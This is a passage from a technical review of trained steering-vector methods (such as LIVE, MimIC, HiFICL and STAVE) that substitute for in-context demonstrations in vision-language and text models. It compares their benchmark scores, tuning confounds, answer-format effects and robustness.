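| LLaVA-Interleave, VQAv2 | 76.12 | 76.01 | 74.98 |
| Idefics2, COCO | 134.38 | 134.01 | 131.34 |
| LLaVA-Interleave, COCO | 131.78 | 129.80 | 129.11 |
| Text tasks | 92.07 | 91.53 | 79.67 |

Adding demonstrations improves results by half a point or less, except for captioning on LLaVA-Interleave, and the long prompts bring back some of the training overhead that HiFICL avoids. The stronger reason for paired training is that it keeps the vectors usable when a prompt contains a demonstration.

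The last column is the most surprising. These vectors were always trained alongside demonstrations, so they never had to replace them, yet Idefics2 still scored 72.41% on VQAv2 with the vectors and no demonstrations. On the text tasks, these vectors did much worse than the other two versions, presumably because the demonstrations had identified the task during training.

### STAVE against the other trained methods

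Ding and colleagues ran each trained method three times with the same 1,000 examples per task. The version of prompt tuning reported here puts its trained tokens at the start of the prompt.

| | Trained values, Idefics2 | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | COCO | Trained values, LLaVA-Interleave | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | – | 47.61 | 29.52 | 80.54 | – | 27.65 | 12.93 | 107.25 |
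| 8-shot | – | 67.44 | 57.35 | 119.25 | – | 68.61 | 48.43 | 118.88 |
| LoRA | 17.6 million | 71.11 | 59.23 | 132.84 | 19.7 million | 74.65 | 53.08 | 129.40 |
| Prompt tuning | 82,000 | 72.75 | 59.20 | 131.03 | 82,000 | 74.73 | 54.22 | 129.72 |
| LIVE | 131,000 | 69.73 | 58.22 | 128.20 | 131,000 | 75.15 | 53.69 | 129.75 |
| MimIC | 263,000 | 71.34 | 59.69 | 132.42 | 17.0 million | 75.19 | 55.74 | 128.09 |
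| HiFICL | 2.2 million | 71.61 | 60.29 | 128.69 | 2.2 million | 75.36 | 54.50 | 130.24 |
| STAVE | 8,192 | 73.43 | 61.00 | 134.18 | 8,192 | 76.07 | 55.81 | 130.53 |

STAVE scores highest in all six comparisons and has the fewest trained values. With LLaVA-Interleave, its leads of 0.07 points on OK-VQA and 0.29 CIDEr points on COCO are too small to be meaningful. The other four leads range from 0.7 to 1.3 points.

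Tuning could account for some of that advantage. Like the earlier papers, Ding and colleagues report results from the epoch that scored best on the evaluation questions, and they set STAVE's learning rate separately for each model and dataset. On OK-VQA with Idefics2, STAVE beat its strongest rival only at learning rates between 0.0007 and 0.002. But STAVE also did well in a stricter test, in which they used separate validation questions to choose checkpoints. With three newer models (InternVL3.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Idefics3) on VizWiz and OK-VQA, it led LIVE, MimIC and HiFICL in five of the six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2 points.

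STAVE's captions on Idefics2 also mentioned absent objects less often (2.2% of the time, compared with 3.3% for HiFICL and 3.5% for MimIC). But they mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present (44.2%, compared with about 46% for the other two).

Prompt tuning, an older method trained on answers alone, beat LIVE, MimIC and HiFICL on VQAv2 with Idefics2, although none of those three papers included it in the main comparison. It is harder to use, since its VQAv2 score changed by up to two points with the position of the tokens, and some runs collapsed at a learning rate that had worked with another random seed.

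### Learned task vectors in text models

Yang and colleagues tried the same idea on text, with a single vector $\theta$. They added $\theta$ to the last token's hidden state at one layer and trained it without demonstrations to minimize $-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$. They called the result a learned task vector and compared it with task vectors and function vectors extracted from 8-shot prompts.

Three of the seven tasks are word tasks, such as naming capitals, a kind of task on which extracted vectors do well. The other four are classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The table shows average accuracy in percent on Llama 3.1 8B.

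| Where the vectors go | Task vector | Function vector | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, middle layer | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
| Fourth token, middle layer | 2.2 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| Last five tokens, middle layer | 18.0 | 31.9 | 86.4 |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2 | 6.1 | 82.4 |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2 | 0.4 | 51.4 |
| Last token, middle layer, with 8 demonstrations | 56.1 | 74.8 | 84.6 |

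With eight demonstrations and no vector, accuracy is just under 80%. At the standard position, the learned vector exceeds that accuracy, while the extracted vectors reach less than half of it. The learned vector is the same size as the extracted ones and is applied at the same place, so the capacity of a single vector can't explain why extraction fails here. LIVE's large lead over PCA-ICV suggests the same for images.

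Training more vectors did not always help. Accuracy fell to 51.4% with separate vectors for five tokens at every fourth layer, which requires at least 40 vectors. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the three simple word tasks.

The learned vector also outperformed two fine-tuning methods on the film reviews, scoring 92.9% compared with 91.6% for a LoRA with twice as many trained values and 85.7% for prefix tuning with the same number as the vector. Another test used longer replies and aimed to make the model favor short-term rewards. A language model graded the answers and rated those produced with the learned vector above those produced with demonstrations.

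However, training on labels can produce a vector that works on little besides its own task. Yang and colleagues took a vector trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and applied it to the other six tasks. It scored 46%, no better than guessing, on a second dataset of the same kind with the same two labels, "true" and "false", and at most 1.3% on the rest. The vector seems to have carried over the two answer words but little of the skill. Vectors for related tasks can still be combined. The sum of a vector for translating English into French and one for turning masculine nouns feminine did both at once, more accurately than demonstrations did.

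### Teacher or labels

Results conflict on whether a teacher helps. Adding one to the answer loss raised LIVE's VQAv2 accuracy by 17 points but lowered HiFICL's by two. The tests used different models, and LIVE copies the teacher's output probabilities, whereas the modified HiFICL copied the teacher's hidden states. A larger open question is why LIVE did so badly when trained on answers alone.

With 1,000 training examples instead of LIVE's 8,000, HiFICL reached 59.71% from answers alone, and Hyper-ICL's module reached 57.11%. All three used Idefics-9b, so the base model does not explain the difference in their results.

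Peng and colleagues suggest that a low-capacity method, with few trained values, learns more robustly from a teacher. This is hard to believe because STAVE, which has a sixteenth as many trained values as LIVE and learns only from answers, beats LIVE on both models in the comparison above. Yang and colleagues' result with 40 or more vectors hints at the opposite, that answers alone may be a poor guide for training many vectors at once.

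Initialization is not a convincing explanation either. HiFICL and STAVE start from zero, and LIVE starts from small random numbers. With a standard deviation of 0.01 and a weight of 0.1, the vector LIVE initially adds at each layer has a length of only about 0.06, and such untrained vectors barely change the model's score.

The remaining explanation is tuning, which can clearly have effects of this size. STAVE lost six points when its steps had the wrong proportions. LoRA on LLaVA-Interleave scored 106.65 CIDEr for Li and colleagues and 129.40 for Ding and colleagues, with the same rank, learning rate and number of examples. Peng and colleagues trained LIVE's vectors with a learning rate of 0.001 on VQAv2 and 0.005 on OK-VQA, and the teacher contributed 17 points on VQAv2 but only six on OK-VQA. We would expect this difference if 0.001 was too low for training on answers alone, although the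 datasets also differ in other ways.

The answer loss may be part of the problem. The formula printed by Peng and colleagues sums over every token in the training query, which would include the question. If their code does the same, the loss on "answers alone" mostly trained the vectors to predict the wording of questions. The top tokens of LIVE's vectors, such as "Question" and "Short", would be consistent with this, but confirming it would require checking the code.

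The evidence against training with a teacher is no stronger. Li and colleagues report only one version of HiFICL with a teacher, and a lower weight on imitation might have avoided the drop in accuracy. Hyper-ICL gained five points on VQAv2 from a teacher that also supplied hidden states. MimIC, which has a teacher, averaged 64.4% on the three newer models, compared with 63.4% for HiFICL. LIVE, MimIC, HiFICL and prompt tuning all scored below zero-shot Qwen-VL on OK-VQA, so accuracy fell there both with and without a teacher.

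Retraining LIVE on answers alone, with a range of learning rates and a loss restricted to the answer tokens, would take little compute and could settle half of the dispute. If it reached the high fifties on VQAv2, a teacher would no longer seem necessary. A full test would train LIVE, HiFICL and STAVE on the same model with each loss (answers, output probabilities, hidden states, and combinations), tune every version separately on validation questions, and repeat the comparison with 100 to 8,000 examples. A teacher should help most when labels are few, because it provides information about every possible answer, not only the one in the dataset.

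A teacher can also produce targets for questions that have no label, a use that none of these comparisons cover. An operator with 32 labelled examples and thousands of unlabelled questions could train a vector by imitation on all of them, but training on answers could use only the 32 labelled examples.

### A substitute for demonstrations, or fine-tuning?

HiFICL uses no demonstrations, so it is odd to call it in-context learning. Li and colleagues also call it "context-aware" parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family that includes LoRA and prompt tuning. Its trained keys and values resemble those of prefix tuning, and Yang and colleagues likewise present their learned vector as a fine-tuning method. All of these methods need gradient descent through the whole model, access to its weights, and usually hundreds of labelled examples, whereas in-context learning can adapt a model to eight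 examples without training.

HiFICL and LoRA differ less than Li and colleagues suggest when they say that HiFICL responds to each query and call LoRA static and "input-agnostic". LoRA's matrices and HiFICL's keys and values are all the same for every query, and only their effect varies. In LoRA, the effect varies because the output the matrices add depends on the input they multiply.

The argument for calling them substitutes is based on how people would use them. The model stays frozen, the prompt keeps its zero-shot length, and an operator can switch tasks by swapping 32 KiB of numbers, which is closer to changing a prompt than to deploying a new model. Training can also require few labels. STAVE lost only a few points when Ding and colleagues trained it on a tenth of the examples, and HiFICL beat eight demonstrations at captioning on Idefics2 after training on about 300 examples.

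There is also some sign of a shared mechanism. Yang and colleagues measured how well the hidden states separated the right label from the wrong one and how closely they pointed toward the label words. By both measures, vectors trained only on answers moved the states toward those of the 8-shot model. Training on answers does not always have this effect, since LoRA trained on them moved Idefics-9b's states the other way.

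These methods can replace demonstrations in the prompt, but they learn the way fine-tuning does, so the fairest comparison is with LoRA and prompt tuning on the same examples. STAVE beats the better of those two by 0.7 to 1.8 points.

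## Whether the vectors convey a task or an answer format

With STAVE's two vectors, LLaVA-Interleave's accuracy on VQAv2 rises from 27.65% to 76.07%. The vectors contain only 8,192 numbers, so the model could probably already do most of what the questions require, such as recognizing buses and counting the sides of stop signs, and the vectors changed how it used those abilities. They may only have made it reply in a word or two. They may instead have indicated which operation to perform, such as counting, or helped it choose between plausible answers, which would be closest to a new skill. Any of these changes would raise the benchmark score, so we can't tell from the score alone which occurred.

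### What the zero-shot scores measure

As with Idefics-9b, published zero-shot scores for newer models differ far more between papers than scores with demonstrations. Li and colleagues, who developed HiFICL, and Ding and colleagues tested the same two models on the same benchmarks, and published their results in March and October 2026. VQAv2 and OK-VQA scores are percentages, and COCO scores are CIDEr.

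| | Zero-shot, March | Zero-shot, October | 8-shot, March | 8-shot, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Interleave, VQAv2 | 13.02 | 27.65 | 68.19 | 68.61 |
| LLaVA-Interleave, OK-VQA | 5.10 | 12.93 | 43.84 | 48.43 |
| LLaVA-Interleave, COCO | 115.16 | 107.25 | 120.85 | 118.88 |
| Idefics2, VQAv2 | 55.39 | 47.61 | 66.20 | 67.44 |
| Idefics2, OK-VQA | 43.08 | 29.52 | 57.68 | 57.35 |
| Idefics2, COCO | 68.28 | 80.54 | 121.19 | 119.25 |

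On the two question-answering benchmarks, the zero-shot scores differ by 8 to 15 points. With eight demonstrations, the difference is about a point or less in three of the four cases and 4.6 points in the fourth.

The wording of the prompt does not explain the difference. Both teams told the model to "provide an answer to the question" using the image and used the labels "Image:", "Question:" and "Answer:". Neither asked for a short answer. Ding and colleagues searched over three candidate outputs at a time, with a limit of 20 tokens. Li and colleagues do not give their decoding settings. Their question-answering baselines for Idefics2 match those of Jiang and colleagues to the second decimal, so these baselines probably come from that earlier paper.

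The scoring rules can also affect the results. The evaluation code cuts each output at the first "stop word", such as "Question" or "Answer", in case the model invents another example. If the output begins with a stop word, nothing is left to score. In one captioning run with HiFICL, Ding and colleagues found 130 such outputs among 1,000, and removing the leading stop word recovered 93 captions.

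LLaVA-Interleave is also handicapped because its language model is a chat model, but the prompt contains none of the markers that separate chat turns. On 99.1% of 1,585 VQAv2 questions, its most likely next token was the marker that opens a new turn. Much of its zero-shot score therefore probably comes from text after that marker, which two evaluations could easily treat differently.

HiFICL's gains are much smaller on related models that answer more readily:

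| | VQAv2, zero-shot | VQAv2, HiFICL | OK-VQA, zero-shot | OK-VQA, HiFICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Interleave | 13.02 | 74.66 | 5.10 | 54.19 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 71.75 | 82.39 | 48.19 | 73.12 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 70.00 | 74.71 | 63.00 | 66.88 |

On VQAv2, LLaVA-Interleave and LLaVA-v1.6 score 57 points apart without steering vectors and about the same with them. Most of LLaVA-Interleave's 62-point gain therefore probably comes from answering in the expected format. The comparison is imperfect because instruction tuning (training a model to follow written requests) often uses questions from these benchmarks.

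Two versions of Idefics2 show the same pattern. MimIC raised the base model's OK-VQA score from 29.5% to 59.7%, and the instruction-tuned model's from 49.4% to 59.3%. Without MimIC, instruction tuning and a slightly different prompt raised the score by about 20 points, two thirds of MimIC's gain on the base model. The remaining ten points are harder to attribute to answer format.

Models do not always follow a written instruction about format, though. In the VizWiz tests by Ding and colleagues, the prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" when a question had no answer. Instruction-tuned Idefics2 still scored only 37.7%, compared with 68.5% for MimIC. On unanswerable questions, the token that STAVE's vectors promoted most was "un", the start of "unanswerable". The vectors seem to have made the model follow a convention that the prompt had already stated.

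### Answers the model has but does not give

Ding and colleagues looked for correct answers inside the frozen models by applying the unembedding matrix to the last token's state after each layer. In seven tests on LMMs, the correct answer's first token ranked first in at least one of the last 40% of layers but not at the output for 10% to 58% of prompts. With STAVE's vectors, the model produced that token for 73% to 95% of those prompts.

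This suggests that the vectors often get the model to output an answer it already has. But the criterion is lenient, because the token counts if it ranks first after any of about a dozen layers. On a yes/no question, the token would often qualify by chance if the model's top answer switched between yes and no across layers.

They then tested STAVE's two vectors separately and together by giving Idefics2 no vector, one vector or both, without retraining, on 1,000 prompts each from VQAv2 and OK-VQA. They recorded whether the correct answer's first token outranked the first tokens of the task's other answers, and whether the model produced that token.

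Without a vector, the model almost never produced the right token, although that token often ranked first. The context vector increased the share of prompts on which the right token ranked first by 10 percentage points on VQAv2 and 14 on OK-VQA, but the model still produced it for only 0.3% and 10.5% of prompts, respectively. The readout vector made the model answer, and using both vectors together gave the best results on both measures.

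The readout vector therefore acts much like a switch for the answer format. LIVE's vectors may act similarly, since they decode to words including "Short" and "answer", but decoded words don't reliably show what a vector does.

Format cannot explain the context vector's effect on the ranking, because the ranking includes only possible answers. Results on yes/no questions also suggest that the vector does not simply favor common answers. With the readout vector alone, Idefics2 wrongly said "yes" to 45% of the questions whose answer was "no". Adding the context vector lowered this to 26%, while Idefics2 still said "yes" to about 80% of the questions whose answer was "yes". A general shift toward "no" would have lowered both rates.

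The other result is that the context vector makes the model's answer depend more on the image. Replacing each image with one from a different question lowered the average probability of each token in the right answer more with the context vector than without it. The extra drop was 21%, 15% and 6% on three tasks.

On yes/no questions, 94% of the accuracy gain remained when the context vector could affect later tokens only in layers 12 to 15. The vector also increased attention from the last token to the image most in those layers. Using the image more involves more than answer format, but it isn't specific to VQAv2, since it should help with almost any question about a photograph.

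The two kinds of vector also have less distinct roles than these tests suggest. When trained alone, either kind came within two points of the pair on VQAv2, so a context vector can learn to make the model answer without a readout vector. Removing one vector after joint training shows how the roles are divided in that pair, but it doesn't show what each kind can do when trained alone.

### One prompt, two tasks

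Text tasks provide the clearest evidence that vectors can convey more than a format. Of the 18 tasks that Ding and colleagues tested, one requires the model to return the first item of a list and another requires the last. These two tasks use the same 200 test prompts and their answers have the same form, so only the vectors indicate which item to return. With each task's vectors, all five language models answered both tasks correctly on every prompt. Without vectors, they did so on at most 2.5% of prompts.

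The result holds for other pairs of tasks that share prompts, such as giving a verb's past tense or its "-ing" form. Across all such pairs, the models with the vectors answered both tasks correctly 92% to 94% of the time. The vectors must therefore select an operation, although in each case the model probably already knew it.

Visual question answering leaves less for a vector to convey, because the question usually states the task. "What color is the bus?" already requires a color as the answer. Ding and colleagues sorted VQAv2 questions by type and found that STAVE promoted color names for questions about color and names of sports for questions about sport. But even without a vector, a simple classifier could identify the question type from LLaVA-Interleave's states with 99.2% accuracy, although the model was about to produce a chat marker.

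### Recognizing the labels and choosing among them

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* separates two things that demonstrations might teach a text model. In sentiment classification, for example, the model has to recognize that the possible answers are "positive" and "negative" and then choose the right one. The study looks for attention heads that specialize in recognizing the possible answers or in choosing between them.

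Let $a$ be a head's output at the last token, $w_y$ the row of the unembedding matrix for label $y$, and $P$ the projection onto the space spanned by the rows for all the labels in the set $Y$. If $y^*$ is the right label, the two scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert_2, \qquad \text{choice} = \frac{1}{\lVert Pa \rVert_2}\cdot\frac{1}{|Y|-1}\sum_{y \ne y^*} a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_y)$$

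An attention head scores high on recognition if much of its output affects the label words, regardless of which label it favors. It scores high on choice if that part of its output raises the correct label above the others.

Removing heads confirmed the distinction. Across seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations, Llama 3 8B almost always answered with one of the labels. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of such answers to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of choice heads cut that share by only about 10 percentage points but reduced accuracy by about 30.

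The study then built steering vectors from each group's average outputs, as with function vectors, and added them at the middle layer when the model processed zero-shot prompts. Vectors from recognition heads raised accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations, while vectors from choice heads helped much less. The recognition vector was the same for every query, so it could not indicate which label was right. The model must have determined that itself once it had the options.

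This supports the view that a vector mainly specifies what kind of answer to give. But averaging put the choice heads at a disadvantage. They push toward "positive" on a positive review and toward "negative" on a negative one, so an average over both should largely cancel out. The weak result shows that averaging loses their information, but it doesn't rule out that a vector made another way could carry it.

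The ranking reversed when the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment. A language model graded the reviews, and vectors from choice heads scored higher than those from recognition heads. The same happened with book reviews that called for more varied sentiments, such as "captivating" or "anticlimactic". It is unclear why averaging did less damage there.

VQAv2 falls between classification and free writing. Its yes/no questions have two labels, so recognizing the options helps a lot. Questions about objects have thousands of possible answers, and knowing that the answer is an object hardly narrows them down. This may be one reason training-free vectors do much worse on visual questions than on simple text tasks.

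### What demonstrations themselves convey

A vector that only reproduces the effect of demonstrations is unlikely to convey more about a task than the demonstrations themselves. In 2024, Baldassini and colleagues found that Idefics-9b, when given retrieved demonstrations, did little better than a majority vote over the answers in those demonstrations. Two 2026 studies tested more directly whether models learn a rule from demonstrations.

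Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, used puzzles in which the model must name the odd one out. A puzzle can have both an odd color and an odd shape, and only the demonstrations show which one counts. Each puzzle came in two versions, one with images and one describing the same items in words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Zero-shot, text | Zero-shot, images | 4-shot, text | 4-shot, images |
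|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 45.2 | 88.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 | 43.6 | 80.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4 | 44.6 | 91.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0 | 48.0 | 89.7 | 78.8 |

A model that could find both odd items but had to guess which one counted would score about 50%. All four models scored higher than that with demonstrations, even when these were images, so they must have learned something about the rule as well as the format. But they learned less from images than from text. With images, they more often applied the wrong rule, and more often applied the right rule but gave the wrong answer.

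Wang and Li traced part of the problem to timing. In the middle layers, each demonstration's label attended to the right object in its image, even when the model then answered the query wrongly. But the query's last token barely attended to the demonstrations until later layers, where the link between label and object had become less reliable. When Wang and Li forced attention to spread evenly over the image tokens, three models' scores fell to 45–52%, close to their zero-shot levels. The fourth model's score fell to zero, which suggests that the change broke its output.

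If other LMMs behave the same way, this could help explain why task vectors fail on visual questions. A task vector comes from a middle layer, where the last token may not have attended to the demonstrations yet. This explanation is untested on Idefics-9b, and information from the demonstrations could also reach the last token indirectly, through the question's tokens.

To rule out recall, Rostami paired each class of image in the demonstrations with an invented word, such as "blorp", so a model could beat the 25% expected from guessing only by learning the pairing from the prompt. Of 11 open models, only Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B clearly beat guessing. They scored 98% and 100% on simple shapes, and 80% and 61% on CIFAR photographs. The other nine scored between 13% and 37% on every task. Four commercial models, since superseded, scored 50% to 89% on CIFAR with eight demonstrations.

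In tests by Li and colleagues, eight demonstrations raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's OK-VQA score by 18 points. Yet the model scored only 21% on the invented CIFAR labels, which is below chance. The CIFAR test was small, but a model that had learned the rule would be unlikely to score that low. Demonstrations can apparently improve a model's answers to visual questions a great deal even if it cannot learn a simple new rule from them.

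Rostami also tried adding a steering vector made from the difference between hidden states with and without demonstrations, but it did not repair a model that lost accuracy as demonstrations accumulated. If the model had never extracted the rule, the vector would have had nothing to transfer, which would explain the failure. A small adapter trained in the connector and the early and middle layers raised accuracy on invented labels from 39% to 91% with 16 demonstrations in the prompt.

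### Experiments that could settle the question

A better zero-shot baseline would show how much of the gain is format. It would use the chat markers a model expects, ask for an answer of one or two words, and score the most probable answer from a fixed list instead of the model's free-form output. Running the same test with the vectors would show how much they improve the choice of answer. Ding and colleagues' ranking test on Idefics2 is close to this, but it covers only the first token and leaves out number questions. For LLaVA-Interleave on VQAv2, results from related models suggest that a good baseline could reach about 70%, which would leave roughly six points of STAVE's 48-point gain to explain.

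Testing whether a vector conveys a rule requires two vectors whose training differs only in the rule. One could train both on the same photographs and the same four invented words, but pair the words with classes differently for each vector. A vector that conveyed only the format and the list of words would score about 25% under either pairing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would suit this test because it can learn such pairings from demonstrations, and STAVE, LIVE, MimIC and HiFICL already run on it.

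A trained vector might pass by memorizing four pairings, which would show that it can store a rule but not that it conveys a general procedure. The odd-one-out puzzles would be a harder test. The model should give different answers to the same image depending on whether the color vector or the shape vector is applied, even when the image contains combinations absent from training. The equivalent task in text is returning the first or last item of a list, which models already do perfectly with vectors.

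## Whether trained vectors hold up outside their training conditions

The trained methods did well when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training examples, used the same template, and had no demonstrations in the prompt. Results are more mixed when those conditions change.

### Putting demonstrations back in the prompt

MimIC and HiFICL train on prompts without demonstrations. Ding and colleagues took vectors trained for captioning and added demonstrations to the prompt at test time, changing nothing else. STAVE normally trains on prompts with and without demonstrations, so they also tested a version trained only on prompts without them. The table gives CIDEr scores on 1,000 COCO images. In the last column, the prompt has four demonstrations whose captions belong to other images.

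| Demonstrations in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4, wrong captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Interleave, MimIC | 134.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| LLaVA-Interleave, HiFICL | 138.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-Interleave, STAVE trained without demonstrations | 135.2 | 11.3 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 25.5 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-Interleave, STAVE | 138.8 | 133.9 | 134.7 | 135.5 | 134.4 | 133.0 |
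| Idefics2, MimIC | 140.4 | 139.3 | 139.1 | 137.3 | 137.6 | 94.5 |
| Idefics2, HiFICL | 137.7 | 114.6 | 129.7 | 66.5 | 136.0 | 21.4 |
| Idefics2, STAVE trained without demonstrations | 141.5 | 141.8 | 142.0 | 142.4 | 143.4 | 138.1 |
| Idefics2, STAVE | 141.8 | 141.1 | 141.6 | 142.5 | 142.1 | 142.1 |

On LLaVA-Interleave, adding a single demonstration to MimIC or HiFICL vectors lowers the caption score to 3. Without vectors, the model scores 107 with no demonstrations and 119 with eight, so only the combination of vectors and demonstrations fails. Even a poor caption usually shares some words with the human ones, so a score of 3 suggests that most of the output was empty or unrelated to the image.

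HiFICL's scores on Idefics2 are also erratic. The two lowest, 66.5 and 21.4, already include Ding and colleagues' correction for the scoring code's stop-word rule, so that rule does not fully explain the variation. The remaining failures were mostly empty outputs.

The collapse seems to come more from the training prompts than from any one design, since STAVE also collapses on LLaVA-Interleave when it is trained without demonstrations. In captioning, STAVE adds nothing to the demonstrations' tokens, so the vectors can cause the collapse without changing the demonstrations directly. The collapse also depends on the model, because the same version of STAVE did slightly better on Idefics2 with correct demonstrations than without them.

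On Idefics2, correct demonstrations barely help STAVE and wrong ones don't hurt it, which suggests that the model largely ignores demonstrations once the vectors are in place. An operator could not expect to improve these captions by adding a good example to the prompt.

The drop is much smaller on text tasks. Averaged over three language models, the version of STAVE trained without demonstrations fell from 91.5% to 88.9% when the prompt contained a demonstration. The normal version stayed at about 92%, and SITE lost about one point.

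Someone who replaces demonstrations with vectors has little reason to use both together. But a conversation in which the user has already asked about several photographs looks much like a prompt with demonstrations, so vectors trained on single questions might fail there. The test with images covered only captioning, so it is unclear whether performance on visual question answering would drop as much.

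### Scores below zero-shot

Qwen-VL scored 57.5% on OK-VQA with no demonstrations or vectors. STAVE was the only trained method in the comparison to improve on this, with 62.4%. MimIC lowered the score to 55.2% and LIVE to 53.9%, and HiFICL also lowered it. Prompt tuning did worst when its trained tokens came after the prompt, at 37.8%.

On VizWiz, however, LIVE raised Qwen-VL's accuracy by 17 points and MimIC raised it by 22, so the failure depends on the combination of model and dataset.

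Ding and colleagues say STAVE succeeds because it trains only 8,192 values, which leaves the model's existing knowledge intact. But the other methods don't fit this explanation well. Prompt tuning trains fewer values than LIVE, and LIVE fewer than MimIC, yet the version of prompt tuning above did the most harm and MimIC the least.

Tuning is at least as plausible an explanation. Ding and colleagues tuned STAVE's learning rate, while MimIC and HiFICL kept the rate of 0.005 from their original papers, which their developers had not chosen for Qwen-VL. Qwen-VL also had less to gain on OK-VQA because it already answered well, so a poorly chosen learning rate could more easily lower its accuracy than raise it. Rerunning MimIC and HiFICL with several learning rates would show whether tuning is the cause.

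Results on three newer models are more encouraging. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Zero-shot | 4-shot | LIVE | MimIC | HiFICL | STAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, VizWiz | 27.7 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| InternVL3.5, OK-VQA | 19.4 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VizWiz | 48.1 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, OK-VQA | 54.5 | 43.0 | 55.3 | 64.6 | 59.8 | 64.9 |
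| Idefics3, VizWiz | 29.9 | 37.6 | 46.9 | 66.7 | 65.6 | 68.7 |
| Idefics3, OK-VQA | 45.2 | 45.9 | 39.3 | 57.2 | 56.5 | 58.7 |

MimIC, HiFICL and STAVE beat both zero-shot and four-shot prompting in all six rows. LIVE is less reliable. It lowered Idefics3's accuracy on OK-VQA by six points. Its three runs on Qwen2.5-VL with VizWiz averaged 53.0% with a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so at least one run must have scored below zero-shot.

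Here too, the size of a gain depends heavily on the zero-shot score. On OK-VQA, STAVE gained 40 points with InternVL3.5 and 10 with Qwen2.5-VL, but the final scores were only six points apart.

### New classes and other kinds of question

The classification tests come closest to measuring whether vectors transfer. Each question shows a texture, flower or bird and offers two possible names, and the model replies with a letter. Ding and colleagues tested the model on classes that never appeared as training queries, so training could not have encoded the right answers in the vectors.

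MimIC's vectors still raised average accuracy across the three datasets, from about 89% to 93% on Idefics2 and from about 83% to 96% on Qwen-VL. A vector could produce these gains by helping the model handle the two-choice format, as long as the model already recognizes the classes. The result shows transfer to new classes within one format, which is easier than transfer to a new kind of question.

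STAVE is also weakest here. It led on textures and flowers with Idefics2, but HiFICL had the best score in the other four comparisons, by up to 1.7 points. Ding and colleagues suggest that HiFICL can add visual evidence specific to each query in every layer, while STAVE relies on what the frozen model already recognizes. But HiFICL's stored keys and values are the same for every query, and it wasn't trained on the test classes either, so its advantage must come from how it uses the model's knowledge of those classes.

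Under the heading of generalizing to more tasks, Jiang and colleagues report results for MimIC on four more benchmarks. They retrained it for these benchmarks, so the results don't test transfer, but they do show that the method isn't limited to the three original datasets. On MME, a collection of 14 perception and reasoning tests, MimIC scored 80.8 on Idefics2, compared with 74.8 for zero-shot and 71.1 for two demonstrations.

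SEED-Bench is less informative. Its questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Idefics-9b scored 27.6% zero-shot and 29.9% with MimIC, and Alipour Talemi and colleagues got 31.9% with Hyper-ICL, all close to chance. Idefics2 scored only 12.9% zero-shot, well below chance, which suggests that many of its replies were not valid choices. Two demonstrations raised this to 47.9% and MimIC to 47.0%, but much of that gain probably came from learning to pick an option.

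Peng and colleagues counted yes/no hallucinations and meaningless answers only on Idefics-9b, and the papers on MimIC, HiFICL and STAVE do not repeat the count. The nearest evidence on whether trained vectors still favor "yes" and "no" is Ding and colleagues' breakdown of VQAv2 scores by question type. On "other" questions, which have the widest range of answers, STAVE beat LIVE, MimIC and HiFICL by 1.3 to 2.6 points on both models tested, and it matched or beat them on yes/no and number questions. STAVE's lead therefore doesn't come from favoring "yes" and "no", but the breakdown doesn't measure how often any method answers "yes" or "no" to questions that call for something else.

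### Training on fewer examples

The main comparisons use 1,000 labelled examples, far more than the handful that in-context learning needs. When Ding and colleagues cut the training set to a tenth of that size, STAVE lost a few points, while MimIC and HiFICL lost far more on Idefics2.

They explain this with a bound on how well the vectors generalize. For $n$ training examples and hidden states of length $d$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss on the training questions differs from the expected loss on new ones by at most

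$$2G\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\log(1+2\rho/\epsilon) + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible loss, $G$ limits how fast the loss can change as the vectors change, $\rho$ limits the vectors' length, and $\epsilon$ can be any positive number up to $\rho$. The $2d$ is the number of values STAVE trains, so a method that trains more would get a looser bound.

However, the bound is too loose to explain the result. Since $\epsilon$ is at most $\rho$, the first logarithm is at least $\log 3$, or about 1.1. With $d = 4096$ and $n = 1000$, the square root is more than 2.1. The bound is therefore more than twice the largest possible loss, which the true difference can never exceed. The bound only starts to rule anything out at about 4,500 examples.

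The number of trained values does not predict how much data a method needs. LIVE trains half as many values as MimIC but needed ten times as many examples to beat 32 in-context demonstrations on VQAv2 with Idefics-9b. The training target, the position of the vectors and the learning rate probably also matter. STAVE appears to learn from less data, but the reason is unclear.

### Captions that name absent objects

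A method can improve a caption's score without making the caption more accurate. Three papers therefore measured how often captions named objects that were not in the image. Alipour Talemi and colleagues added a score for Hyper-ICL to Jiang and colleagues' earlier scores. In the table, "absent" is CHAIRs, the share of captions that name an absent object, and "present" is recall, the share of objects in the image that the captions name. All figures are percentages. The demonstrations row uses 32 demonstrations for Idefics-9b and eight for Idefics2. Li and colleagues, who developed HiFICL, produced the first set of Idefics2 results, and Ding and colleagues produced the second.

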